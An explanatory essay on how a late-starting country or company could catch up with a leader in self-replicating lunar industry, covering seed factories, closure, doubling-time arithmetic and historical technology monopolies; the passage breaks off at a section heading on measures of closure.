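# How a Latecomer Could Catch Up in Self-Replicating Space Industry

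## What self-replicating space industry is and what a latecomer would have to obtain

Self-replicating space industry is a proposed form of industry that would use local rock and sunlight on the Moon, an asteroid or another body to build more of its own factories. No such industry exists. An ordinary lunar factory would produce goods at a steady rate, and its owner would have to launch a second factory from Earth to double the output. A self-replicating factory would build the second one itself, the two would build two more, and the total would keep doubling until material, energy or room ran out. The first to start would hold a lead that grew along with the factories, and a latecomer would have to find a way to close it.

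A workshop that can build a working copy of itself from raw materials and energy is a replicator. In such a workshop on the Moon, robots would dig soil, furnaces and chemical plants would extract metals, silicon and oxygen from it, casting machines and 3D printers would turn these into parts, and other robots would assemble the parts. The seed factory is the smallest set of equipment from which such an industry can grow, and it has to be shipped from Earth. The industry's doubling time is the time it needs to double its productive mass. If a 100-tonne seed grows to 200 tonnes of equipment after one year of work and 400 tonnes after two, the doubling time is one year. The copies need not be exact. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), one of several such proposals, defines doubling as a doubling of the factory's mass, energy production and output of machines,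 whatever the new equipment looks like.

Now suppose the workshop can make everything except the microchips in its controllers. Closure is the share of a replicator's own parts, materials and processes that it can supply itself, and with full closure it imports nothing. This workshop falls a little short because it must import the chips. They are its vitamin parts, which weigh very little but without which growth stops. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA study, applies closure to energy and information as well as materials. A factory that had all the metal and power it needed but took every instruction from operators on Earth would still depend on outside supply.

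### Where the idea came from

In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself by using a description of itself twice. A constructor reads the description and builds what it describes. A copier duplicates the description without interpreting it. A controller runs the two in order, puts the new description into the new machine and switches it on. This answers the common objection that the description, being part of the machine, would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on machines that construct other machines, adopts this solution as its starting point.

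*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) describes a constructor that follows its instructions but does not copy them. Its offspring cannot reproduce until somebody supplies new instructions from outside. A latecomer with a factory but not its design files would be in much the same position.

Von Neumann also described, informally, a robot adrift in a "sea" of spare parts, which picks them up one at a time, checks each against its instruction tape and joins the right ones together. The weakness is that the parts are supplied ready-made. Freitas and Gilbreath's report gives the extreme case, a robot that "reproduces" just by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished. Any claim of self-replication therefore depends on what the machine starts with, and starting with dirt is harder than starting with finished parts.

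NASA began studying the hard version, full self-replication, at the end of the 1970s. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a 1979 working group that considered making a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon from an initial payload of 100 tonnes. This would have taken 6,000 years with machines that only made solar cells, but fewer than 20 if the machines first made more machines. NASA then funded a ten-week summer study in 1980, whose leaders planned to avoid full self-replication because it was controversial. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, insisted that somebody look at it, and four participants left to form a separate team.

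Their design was a circular factory, 120 metres across once unpacked, with mining robots working a pit around its edge. Inside, a chemical section would separate the soil into useful elements, a fabrication section would cast and machine parts, and an assembly section would put them together. A canopy of solar cells would cover these sections, and a central computer would control them. The seed weighed 100 tonnes and would make 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year.

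Both of those numbers are still in use, but they were assumptions. The team chose 100 tonnes as a trial value, partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much to the lunar surface and partly because it lay between the figures in earlier studies. The one-year replication time was a trial value too. When the team added up the subsystems, the total ranged from 63 to 146 tonnes, with a power demand of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, and they called the component figures "only crude estimates". The growth projections also depend on how they are read. In the report's text, output reaches about a million tonnes a year within ten years, but the report's table allows two calendar years for each working year, and the million-tonne figure assumes a fast mode in which all the machines cooperate on each new unit. Simple doubling gives 51,200 tonnes a year at the same point.

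Frosch left with the change of administration in 1981, and the new leadership did not fund the plan.

Later proposals mostly try to launch less. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) starts with about 7.7 tonnes of equipment: excavators, small chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers and three humanoid robots operated remotely from Earth. This equipment cannot copy itself, but it can make cruder machines, which are about two and a half times as heavy for the same work because the first lunar alloys would be poor. Those machines then make somewhat better ones. By the sixth generation, after a decade or two, the industry makes its own computer chips and needs nothing from Earth. The total landed mass is 12 tonnes in the slow version and 41 in the fast one. In the slow version the equipment stays near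 100 tonnes before growth takes off, so Metzger and colleagues agree with the 1980 team about the size of the system, but want most of it to come from the Moon.

Their result depends heavily on printing speed. The baseline assumes each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial machines at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15, and at that rate a single generation could take ten years. They suggest printing moulds and casting the parts instead, which is sensible, though the argument still rests on spreadsheet calculations. They also leave out the cost of developing the technology. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, favours a small seed that does copy itself. *Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread* (Ellery, 2021) proposed landing one 10-tonne factory at a cost of $7.5 billion.

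### What exists in 2026

No publicly known machine can build a complete copy of itself from raw materials. Even Ellery (2025), who is among the most confident in the field, calls self-replication only a "near-term capability" in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, meaning that nobody has it yet. In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) thinks an independent machine industry off Earth is nearly realizable over several decades to a century, but only with much better robots and planning.

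The 1980 team's development plan gives a fair scale for judging the hardware. A computer with robot arms would first assemble a copy of itself from finished subassemblies such as circuit cards and limb sections. It would then work from smaller parts such as chips, motors and gears, and after that it would build the machines that make those parts. The last step would be to start from raw soil. The team expected this to be the hardest step because the factory would also have to produce every alloy and process chemical it uses.

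Present work is near the bottom of that scale. Robots on Earth routinely assemble machines from prefabricated parts, and some printers can make a few of their own components. The RepRap, a desktop 3D printer, can print some of its own plastic parts, according to *Self-replicating "living" machines for lunar settlement* from Space Settlement Progress. Motors are the next obstacle, since a printer that could print motors and their control circuits could in principle print moving machines, including other printers. *3D Printed Motor*, a paper from Carleton, reports working prototypes of several direct-current motors with printed cores, windings, insulation and magnets. Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues (2025) continue in the same direction in *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Electronics are further off. In an older news report, *Self-Replicating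 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, Ellery expected them to take much longer than the motor.

Manufacturing in space has barely begun. *Building in Space With Laser "Origami"* (Universe Today) reports that in 2024 a European Space Agency printer aboard the International Space Station made the first metal part produced in space. It also describes a University of Florida team using a laser to bend glass made from simulated lunar soil. *Ay'da sanayi devrimi masada!* (Halk TV) covers a European project that plans to turn simulated soil into conductive inks for printed electronics. Both soil projects are taking place on Earth. The American company Interlune (2026) is preparing an instrument that would heat lunar soil on the Moon and measure the gases released, which the company says will be a first. The payload should be ready for launch in 2028. In September 2026, NASA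 was still asking for proposals on the basic technology of a Moon base, according to *NASA Calls for Proposals to Accelerate Lunar Surface Technologies* (Low, 2026).

SpaceX has the most ambitious plan on record. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's regulatory filings describe lunar factories that would build AI satellites from local aluminium, titanium and silicon, with chips and some other materials coming from Earth. Elon Musk told investors in August that robots would help scale up manufacturing on the Moon, but the Indian Express article *SpaceX plans to build factories on the Moon, says Elon Musk* noted that the company had given no detailed plan for those robots. Building satellites is also some way from building more factories. If SpaceX has to land every new production line from Earth, its lunar industry will grow only as fast as its rockets can deliver them.

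### The five things a follower needs

The leader is the state, company or bloc that first runs a replicating space industry, and the follower is one that starts later. To start its own industry, the follower has to obtain designs, working hardware, practical skill, imported parts, and a way to launch and power the first seed.

The designs may be the easiest part to physically carry away. Freitas and Gilbreath's report estimates that describing the whole 100-tonne seed would take about 272 billion bits of computer memory, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. The team thought its information estimates were probably too high, but a real design with software and test records could easily be larger.

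Besides the designs, the follower needs at least one complete, working seed, whether it builds, buys or takes it. It also needs people or AI systems with the skill to keep the seed working. The 1980 team described closure as an iterative process in which engineers find a part that the factory cannot make, add a machine to make it, and then discover that the new machine also contains parts the factory cannot make. Anyone who has repeated this process many times knows things that may never have been recorded in the design files.

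A latecomer would need imported parts for as long as closure is incomplete, as it is at first in every near-term proposal. It would need launch and power from the start, because the seed has to reach the Moon and have a power supply until it can make its own solar cells. Small seeds need much less power. Metzger and colleagues' first set of equipment draws about 64 kilowatts, compared with a nominal 1.7 megawatts for the 1980 team's seed.

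| What the follower needs | Ways it might get it |
|---|---|
| Designs | Steal them, or work them out again, perhaps with copied AI systems |
| Working hardware | Capture a machine, buy a seed factory, or build one from the designs |
| Practical skill | Hire the leader's engineers, copy the AI systems that do the engineering, or learn by trial and error |
| Imported parts | Buy them, make them at home, or redesign the factory to do without them |
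| Launch and power for the first seed | Use its own rockets or pay for a launch, and send solar arrays or a small reactor along |

One acquisition can cover several rows. A seed factory bought with its software and a stock of chips would bring hardware, designs and some of the imports together, though the buyer might still be unable to repair it. A shortage in any row can also hold up the rest. For example, a follower with perfect drawings but no access to chips could not put the drawings to use. A follower could also compete by skipping the leader's design and developing a later technology that doubles faster, but it would then have to create most of the first row for itself.

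### Matching the technology and matching the industry

A follower that obtains all five has caught up in the quality of its machines but not in their quantity. Suppose the leader lands a 100-tonne seed that doubles every year, and the follower lands an identical one four years later. By then the leader has 1,600 tonnes of machines, and it will continue to have sixteen times as many as the follower if both keep doubling at the same rate.

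How much this matters depends on what the follower wants. A country that wants its own supply of satellites, or wants to stop depending on the leader for them, may be content with the technology and a few years' growth. But a country that fears the leader will occupy the best sites first, or outbuild it in a conflict, cares about total accumulated tonnage, and matching the leader's machines is not enough to catch up on that measure. The follower must also double faster than the leader, start from a much larger seed, or wait for the leader's growth to slow. Theft, hiring and purchase can shorten the imitation lag, the time between the leader's first working version and the follower's, but copying the design does not give the follower the growth the leader has already had.

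## Measuring a head start in doublings

The size of a lead depends on how many times the leader's industry has doubled before the follower's seed starts work. If both sides begin with the same seed and double at the same steady rate, the leader's mass exceeds the follower's by this factor:

lead = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If industry doubles once a year, a follower four years behind faces the 16-fold lead already described. If it doubles every three months, the same four years contain sixteen doublings, and the lead is 65,536-fold.

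| Doubling time | 1-year delay | 4-year delay | 12-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1-fold | 1.7-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 16-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 65,536-fold | about 280 trillion-fold |

The ratio then stays fixed, as it does between national economies that grow at the same rate. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the example of the American economy, which would remain eight times the size of Britain's. But the difference in tonnes keeps growing. When the follower lands its 100 tonnes, a leader that doubles every year is 1,500 tonnes ahead, and ten years later the gap is more than 1.5 million tonnes.

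The formula also gives the value of a catch-up route. Suppose a follower working alone would start 12 years late, and stolen drawings or hired engineers cut that to four. At one doubling a year, the gap shrinks from 4,096-fold to 16-fold, a 256-fold reduction. With a five-year doubling time, saving the same eight years reduces the gap only about threefold. A follower in a slow-growing industry therefore has much less to gain from copying quickly.

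### Landing a bigger first seed

A follower with enough rockets could make up the missing doublings by landing a larger first seed. It would need a seed 16 times as large, or 1,600 tonnes, if it were four years behind, and 409,600 tonnes if it were twelve years behind. Each further year spent building and launching would double the amount. Landing 100 tonnes every year indefinitely would only cut a 16-fold gap to about 8-fold, because the later shipments would have less time to grow.

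In 2026 a space-governance researcher made a similar calculation for a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, and got a higher figure. In this scenario a company or country launches some collectors and uses their power to mine asteroids and build more. The researcher estimated that the collector area would grow about 80-fold in four years and about 150-fold in five. If the first mover spent $500 million to start, a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up, and might be unable to build and launch that much equipment. If the collector area instead doubled every year, the rival would need $8 billion after four years and about $2 trillion after twelve.

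Most of the difference between 16-fold and 80-fold comes from the growth rate. Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling about every seven and a half months. The researcher had reworked a model from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), in which machines take Mercury apart to make solar collectors. The job takes 31 years, but the machines mine about 99 percent of the material in the last four, which is roughly 100-fold growth over those years.

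The 80-fold figure also assumes that the rival already has the technology and lacks only the hardware, that its costs rise in proportion to the area it launches, and that neither side attacks the other. The cost assumption is probably too pessimistic, since the rival would pay for development only once, however many copies it launched. But the technology assumption favors the rival, because ordering sixteen seeds would help only a country that can already build a working one.

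One reader argued in the comments that anybody able to run self-replicating industry in space could also run it on Earth, and would be in too much of a hurry to wait a year before starting, so long gaps would arise only between those with the technology and those without it. The researcher replied that a weaker power on Earth might still overtake a stronger one by investing heavily in space first. Another reader pointed out that most of the necessary technology does not exist, and that developing it quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which could hardly stay secret. A third doubted that space added much, because growth on Earth might settle the contest first. The researcher also conceded that the estimate of 20 to 60 years for a complete swarm was poorly justified, and has not published the reworked model behind it.

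These objections weaken the 80-fold figure as a forecast, but the underlying arithmetic still holds. A latecomer could plausibly use brute force to make up a delay of a few doublings, but would have no realistic chance of making up twelve.

### Where the doubling has to stop

Doubling soon uses up even an enormous supply of material. Mercury has a mass of roughly 10^23 kilograms, and a 100-tonne seed would reach that mass after about 60 doublings, which would take 60 years at one doubling a year or 15 years at one every three months. A supply a hundred times smaller would run out only about seven doublings sooner. The industry may run out of land much earlier. If every 100 tonnes of factory occupied a circle 120 metres across, like the 1980 NASA design, the industry would cover a planet the size of Mars after about 34 doublings.

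The effect on the lead at that point depends on who owns the material. If leader and follower draw on one shared pool and each keeps what it has turned into machines, a 16-fold lead leaves the leader with 16/17 of the total, or about 94 percent. The follower's four-year delay then becomes a permanent disadvantage, because no material is left for it to expand.

Suppose instead that the leader and the follower have equal claims, and neither can use the other's. When the leader has filled its claim, the follower has filled a sixteenth of its own. The follower catches up after four more doublings, which take four years. If the claims are unequal, the final ratio of the two industries' sizes is the ratio of their claims, whoever started first.

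Reserved claims would have to be in place before the last few doublings, but there is more time for this than the size of the lead suggests. Half of a shared pool is used in the final doubling, and ten doublings before the end about 99.9 percent of it is still untouched. The leader could shorten this period by claiming material long before it could use it. Forethought makes a similar argument about whole economies, that a country far ahead in technology would eventually reach the limits of what technology can do and others would catch up, unless it had used its temporary lead to seize the resources of the solar system. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 90 percent of those resources.

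Early claims might also be hard to hold. The researcher who gave the 80-fold figure notes that a rival could place its collectors closer to the Sun and shade the existing ones.

### Published estimates of the doubling time

A modest error in the doubling time greatly changes the lead, because the doubling time is in the exponent. The one-year figure in the 1980 NASA study was only an assumption. Several recent estimates are also close to one year, but they are for industry on Earth after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do.

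AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to estimate how quickly an economy could produce another set of its own equipment if machines did all the work. Forethought's interview *How fast is post AGI growth* uses the same method and reaches much the same answer, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Because they share a method, the two should count as one piece of evidence.

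Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, tentatively estimate that robots could double their own numbers in "on the order of a year" with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, partly because fruit flies, which have brains and can carry out fairly complex behaviour, double their populations in days. Fruit flies show that such speeds are physically possible, but they are weak evidence about a factory that has to make furnaces and solar cells.

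Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates how much faster manufacturers could expand if demand surged as it did during the Second World War or the war in Ukraine. The result is a doubling time for annual robot output. It does not measure self-replication, because the whole existing economy supplies the parts.

The space figures are harder to interpret. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, growth at the end of the project implies a doubling time of about seven months, even though turning mined material into working collectors takes five years. Growth is this fast because each batch of collectors supplies enough energy to launch many times its own mass. The model leaves out what it takes to refine the material and build the infrastructure, so it mainly describes how quickly the energy supply could grow. The six-generation plan for bootstrapping lunar industry is slower.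 Its slow version lands 12 tonnes and ends with 156 tonnes after about 20 years, an average doubling time of roughly five years. Its fast version turns 41 landed tonnes into as many as 40,000, or one doubling every two years if it also takes about 20 years.

| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time | What a four-year delay would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar bootstrapping plan | Mass of lunar equipment | About 2 to 5 years | 1.7-fold to 4-fold |
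| AI Frontiers | Physical output of an automated economy | About 1 year | 16-fold |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Number of robots, at first | About 1 year | 16-fold |
| Epoch AI | Annual output of established robot types | 10 to 16 months | 8-fold to 28-fold |
| Epoch AI | Annual output of four-legged robots | 5 to 8 months | 64-fold to nearly 800-fold |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | Material mined from Mercury, late in the project | About 7 months (implied) | About 100-fold |

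A one-year doubling time is convenient for worked examples, but it looks optimistic for the first lunar factories. None of the one-year estimates accounts for the fact that a lunar factory can't simply buy a replacement bearing, as a factory on Earth can, but has to make it from soil or wait for a delivery. Replication could also be far slower. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a 1980 design by Robert Freitas for a self-replicating probe that would need 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathers fuel slowly. At that pace, a four-year delay would leave a latecomer less than 1 percent behind.

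### Errors in applying the formula

The delay runs from the day the leader's industry starts doubling to the day the follower's does. A common mistake is to count from announcements, landings or first demonstrations, which can all come well before doubling starts. Suppose the leader lands its seed and then spends three years fixing production loops that do not close. A follower that lands four years after the leader, with a design that works at once, is only one year behind in growth. With a one-year doubling time, the gap is 2-fold instead of 16-fold. Counting from the wrong date can also understate the gap. A follower that decides to compete in year four but needs two years to build and launch its seed is six years behind, and the gap is 64-fold. Such waits are normal even on Earth. Epoch AI reports that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years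 in most Western countries.

The leader's starting date may also be uncertain. The researcher who studied the Dyson swarm case thinks a growing swarm could pass for an ordinary asteroid-mining business, but puts only about a 20 percent chance on anyone managing this, and then only briefly.

The growth rate is also unlikely to stay constant. From cost trends in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If it takes three doublings, a middle case, a leader starting with the 100-tonne seed completes its first three doublings in three years, the next three in 18 months, and the three after that in nine months. When the follower lands in year four, the leader is already 32 times as large. A year later, the gap is 128-fold if the follower has to learn every improvement for itself, but still 32-fold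 if it can copy each one as soon as the leader makes it. In an accelerating industry, continuing access to the leader's improvements is therefore worth much more than a single theft of the original design.

This acceleration cannot last, because the schedule in this example would give the leader infinite mass after six years. Some physical limit must intervene before then. Forethought thinks growth is likely to accelerate after AGI, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration. It also regards copying as the most serious obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest, because the leader would need a large, coordinated effort to prevent it.

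Growth can also slow, sometimes because the leader chooses to slow it. In the factory design that Freitas and Merkle describe, the seed grows to a predetermined size, after which its owner would have to start new seeds to keep expanding. Dependence on imports can also slow growth. Suppose that in year four the leader has 1,600 tonnes of machines and can import only enough microchips to add another 1,600 tonnes each year. A follower that starts then with 100 tonnes, and has enough chips to keep doubling annually, catches up seven years later, when each has 12,800 tonnes.

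## How long past monopolies on strategic technologies lasted

The lead formula takes a delay as an input, and nobody can measure that delay for an industry that does not exist. The best substitute is how long earlier leaders were the only ones with an important technology. The table gives five well-known cases. The first four are among the technology races in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

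| Technology and milestone | First holder | Second holder | Time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Two-stage fusion bomb, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Intercontinental missile, first full-range flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 1 year 3 months |
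| Satellite, first launch to orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Orbital rocket booster, first upright landing | SpaceX, December 2015 | Blue Origin, November 2025 | 9 years 11 months |

The median monopoly lasted three years, and the longest of the four Cold War monopolies lasted a little over four. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes American policymakers, officers and scientists of the 1940s as obsessed with predicting when another country would have an atomic bomb. Spies helped the Soviet Union build one, and *Notes on Dark Sun* points out that the United States had also given the Soviets a great deal through Lend-Lease, the wartime aid programme.

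The length of these lags can depend heavily on the milestone chosen. The United States tested a two-stage fusion bomb, which uses a fission explosion to compress and ignite a separate charge of fusion fuel, three years before the Soviet Union. But in August 1953, nine months after the American test, the Soviet Union tested a simpler bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. The American device of 1952 was far too bulky for any aircraft to carry. The Soviet Union dropped its two-stage bomb from an aircraft in 1955, and the United States did not drop one until May 1956. So the United States was three years ahead, nine months ahead or six months behind, depending on what counts as having the bomb. The same problem will arise with replicators. One country could claim to be first with a machine that copies itself in a test hall on Earth, and another with a lunar factory that makes most of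 its own parts, long before either has an industry that keeps doubling.

The first country to test a strategic technology may also go on to build very little of it. The Soviet Union was first to fly an intercontinental missile over its full range, and many American experts concluded that it was ahead in missiles generally. But a 1961 American intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American ones (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). The United States had gone from second place to a tenfold lead in about three years. This can happen with ordinary weapons because an early start gives only a few extra years of production, which a rival with more factories can soon match. A self-replicating industry would be different because its early output would itself have become factories.

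### Ten years alone in landing rocket boosters

Booster landing is the only recent case in the table and the only one from the space industry. A booster is the lower stage of a rocket, which usually falls into the sea after the first part of the climb. SpaceX landed one from its Falcon 9 rocket in December 2015. Blue Origin landed its much larger New Glenn booster on a ship on 13 November 2025, as it announced in *New Glenn Launches NASA’s ESCAPADE, Lands Fully Reusable Booster* (2025). By then SpaceX had made 532 successful landings, according to Wicho's *Blue Origin consigue recuperar la primera etapa de su cohete New Glenn* (2025).

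Wicho notes that Blue Origin first recovered New Shepard, a small rocket that goes to the edge of space and straight back down, almost exactly ten years earlier. That was a few weeks before SpaceX's first landing. A company can evidently match the leader in one difficult skill and still need a decade to build the whole system around it.

Two Chinese rockets reached orbit in December 2025 but lost their boosters. On 10 July 2026 the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation caught the booster of its Long March 10B in a net at sea on the rocket's maiden flight. Nobody else has managed such a recovery on a first launch, according to *China's long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone* (Billings, 2026). The Beijing startup LandSpace landed its Zhuque-3 on legs in August, as *Touchdown! Private Chinese rocket aces landing on 2nd-ever flight* (Wall, 2026) reports.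 SpaceX was alone for ten years, and then three other organisations recovered boosters within about nine months. If a secret had been holding them back, they would probably not have succeeded so close together. It seems more likely that they began serious work late, once Falcon 9 had shown that reuse pays, although the dates alone cannot prove this.

None of the three is near SpaceX in actual use. Falcon 9 flew 165 times in 2025, roughly as often as all other orbital rockets combined, according to Wall. Blue Origin reflew a recovered booster in April 2026, but with new engines, and the satellite ended up in the wrong orbit (*Blue Origin reuses huge New Glenn rocket for 1st time*, 2026). A New Glenn exploded the next month (Spaceflight Now, *Blue Origin outlines return to flight logistics for its New Glenn rockets*, 2026), and the company's target for the next flight has slipped to January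 2027 (EconoTimes, *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports*, 2026). In November 2026 LandSpace was still testing its recovered engines. All nine passed (Global Times, *All 9 recovered engines from China’s Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests*), but the company had not yet flown a booster twice.

SpaceX also leads in satellites, with more than 10,000 working Starlink satellites in orbit, while the two large Chinese networks, Guowang and Qianfan, have about 200 each. Business Standard's *China's LandSpace makes history, recovers rocket booster after launch* attributes this gap partly to China's lack of a reusable rocket like Falcon 9. SpaceX has lost its monopoly on recovering boosters, but it still has about 50 times as many satellites as either Chinese network, even though its boosters can't replicate themselves.

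### How quickly companies copy each other

*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) uses a larger sample than five. It covers 46 major product innovations in the United States and measures the time from each product's commercial introduction until later competitors began to enter the market. The average was almost 33 years around 1900 and 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. In the running example, in which the leader's 100-tonne seed doubles every year, a lag of 3.4 years gives the leader about an 11-fold lead. A lag of 33 years would make the lead more than eight billion-fold, but the leader would run out of material before reaching that size.

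Lags are short partly because companies are bad at keeping secrets. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how it worked within about a year of its appearance.

But using information takes longer than getting it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures how quickly ideas spread, using the most common delay before others cite them. It finds a delay of 3.3 years for science passing between firms and 4.8 years for technology between the same firms. The two studies measure different things, so their figures can't be subtracted from each other, but both are consistent with a rival learning the essentials in the first year or so and spending several more turning them into its own technology.

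Mansfield had studied that second stage earlier, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), which used figures on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, copying a product cost about 65 percent as much as developing the original and took about 70 percent as long. Competitors had copied about 60 percent of the patented products within four years. In roughly one case in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the original firm had practical know-how that its patents did not reveal. A seed factory could easily be one of these expensive cases, because patents would also not reveal closure know-how, the practical knowledge needed to make every production loop work without outside supply.

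### Whether complex machines have become harder to copy

Weapons, unlike consumer products, may be getting harder to copy. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that an exponential rise in complexity has made imitation steadily harder. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with so many big guns that it made older ones obsolete, and Imperial Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years later. China has had far longer to match American fighter jets and still struggles to do so. Its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the American F-22, and the lag is longer still if the J-20 is not the F-22's equal.

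*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* disputes the "advantage of backwardness", the idea that a rising state catches up cheaply because it can use research that others have paid for. Gilli and Gilli think this worked when machines were simple enough to understand by looking at them. In a modern aircraft, a very large number of small faults can each ruin a mission, and engineers learn to find them only by working through large projects. In an article for War on the Rocks, they give the example of software with 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a million-line program would have 5,900 defects, and a modern fighter's software is longer than that. They therefore expect spying and reverse engineering to yield less than they once did, as they told Gady (2019) in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*.

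Critics of Gilli and Gilli think they overlook other barriers. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points to export controls, intellectual property law and anti-proliferation treaties, and argues that states need such treaties because the technical barriers are too low. It also says Gilli and Gilli write little about the arms trade, which lets a country buy what it cannot make. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that China's industry lags in jet engines and aerospace software as well as stealth, and that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues continued the debate in *Correspondence* (2019), published in *International Security*, where the original paper had appeared.

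The two explanations imply different things about how a lead in replicators would end. If legal controls are the main barrier, a monopoly on seed factories would last only as long as the leader and its allies kept the controls in place. If the main barrier is complexity, the leader could stay ahead for years even if it guarded its secrets poorly. China has faced both barriers at once, so its experience doesn't show how much each has held it back.

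A seed factory resembles a fighter more than a battleship, because a fault in any of its sections can stop the rest. But a fighter is useful only if it can compete with the best opposing aircraft, whereas a seed factory only has to copy itself, so a crude one would be enough to start. If the follower's industry doubled every 15 months and the leader's every 12, the follower's would still work, but it would fall behind by another factor of four every ten years. Complexity is therefore a stronger reason to expect the follower to have worse machines than to expect it to have none.

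### What the cases leave out

The table includes only technologies that have a second holder, which biases the lags downwards. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, and no other country has done so. The Soviet Union tried and gave up, and Billings gives 2030 as China's target. If China meets it, the American monopoly will have lasted 61 years. A table compiled in October 2025 would also have left out booster landing, and the median lag would have been about two years instead of three. Adding the Moon landing raises the median only to about three and a half years, but it shows that a wait of half a century is a real possibility.

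Famous cases are also a poor sample because they overrepresent technologies that rivals pursued hard. Books about strategy rarely cover a technology that nobody else wanted for thirty years. Agarwal and Gort's sample has a similar problem because it consists of major innovations, which are the most likely to attract competitors. They also count the lag as over when competitors start to enter, however small those competitors are, so matching the leader's industry would take a country longer.

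The table also has fewer independent cases than rows. The first four cases involve the same two countries, which were spending enormous sums to keep up with each other. The rocket that launched the first satellite was a version of the first Soviet intercontinental missile, so the satellite and missile rows mostly record a single Soviet lead in large rockets.

The second holder of a technology may have developed it independently. The United States was already developing its own satellites when the Soviet Union launched the first one, and it launched its own four months later, too soon for anyone to have copied a satellite and its rocket from scratch. The lag reflects how close together two parallel projects finished and is almost no evidence of how long imitation takes, so a follower that waits to see whether the leader's seed works should ignore it.

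### The starting estimate in doublings

Four years is a reasonable middle estimate of the lag. The fission monopoly lasted that long, the figure for later commercial products is close at 3.4 years, and competitors in the 1981 study had copied 60 percent of the patented products within four years. One year is about right for a short lag, where the rival is nearly finished when the leader succeeds, as the Americans were with their missile. Ten years is a fair figure for a long lag, since booster landing took that long and the J-20 took at least as long. The three lags work out as follows for the leader in the running example.

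| Lag | Closest precedent | Leader's doublings | Leader's mass when the follower starts | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Intercontinental missile | 1 | 200 tonnes | 2-fold |
| 4 years | Fission bomb | 4 | 1,600 tonnes | 16-fold |
| 10 years | Booster landing | 10 | 102,400 tonnes | 1,024-fold |

All three lags are within ordinary experience, yet the leads they produce differ by a factor of 500. If the three were equally likely, the average lead would be 347-fold, compared with 16-fold for the middle case, because the ten-year case contributes nearly all of the average. Planning only for the middle case would therefore underrate the danger of a long delay. The choice of lag matters much less if the doubling time is five years, since even a ten-year lag then gives only a 4-fold lead.

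The four-year estimate also assumes that the follower is already developing its own seed when the leader's begins to double. If the leader spends 15 years developing its seed and a copier needs 70 percent as long, the average in the 1981 study, the follower will need ten and a half years. A follower that starts only when the leader's seed works will therefore be ten and a half years late and face a roughly 1,400-fold lead. If it starts halfway through the leader's programme, it will be three years late and face an 8-fold lead.

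The second figure is probably too favourable to the follower, because the 70 percent comes from products that a competitor could buy and take apart, and a half-finished programme has no products for sale. A follower that had to do all the work itself and took the full 15 years would be seven and a half years late and face a lead of about 180-fold. It would still be about eight times better off than the follower that waited.

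## Finding the parts a copier cannot make

A follower that starts early can still land a seed that stops growing because it runs out of a part it cannot make. The leader has the same problem until its own industry reaches full closure, and how each side handles it can widen or shrink the lead. An engineer has to go through a replicator's whole parts list to find where it depends on Earth, and the answer varies a lot with how the engineer measures closure.

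### Five measures of closure

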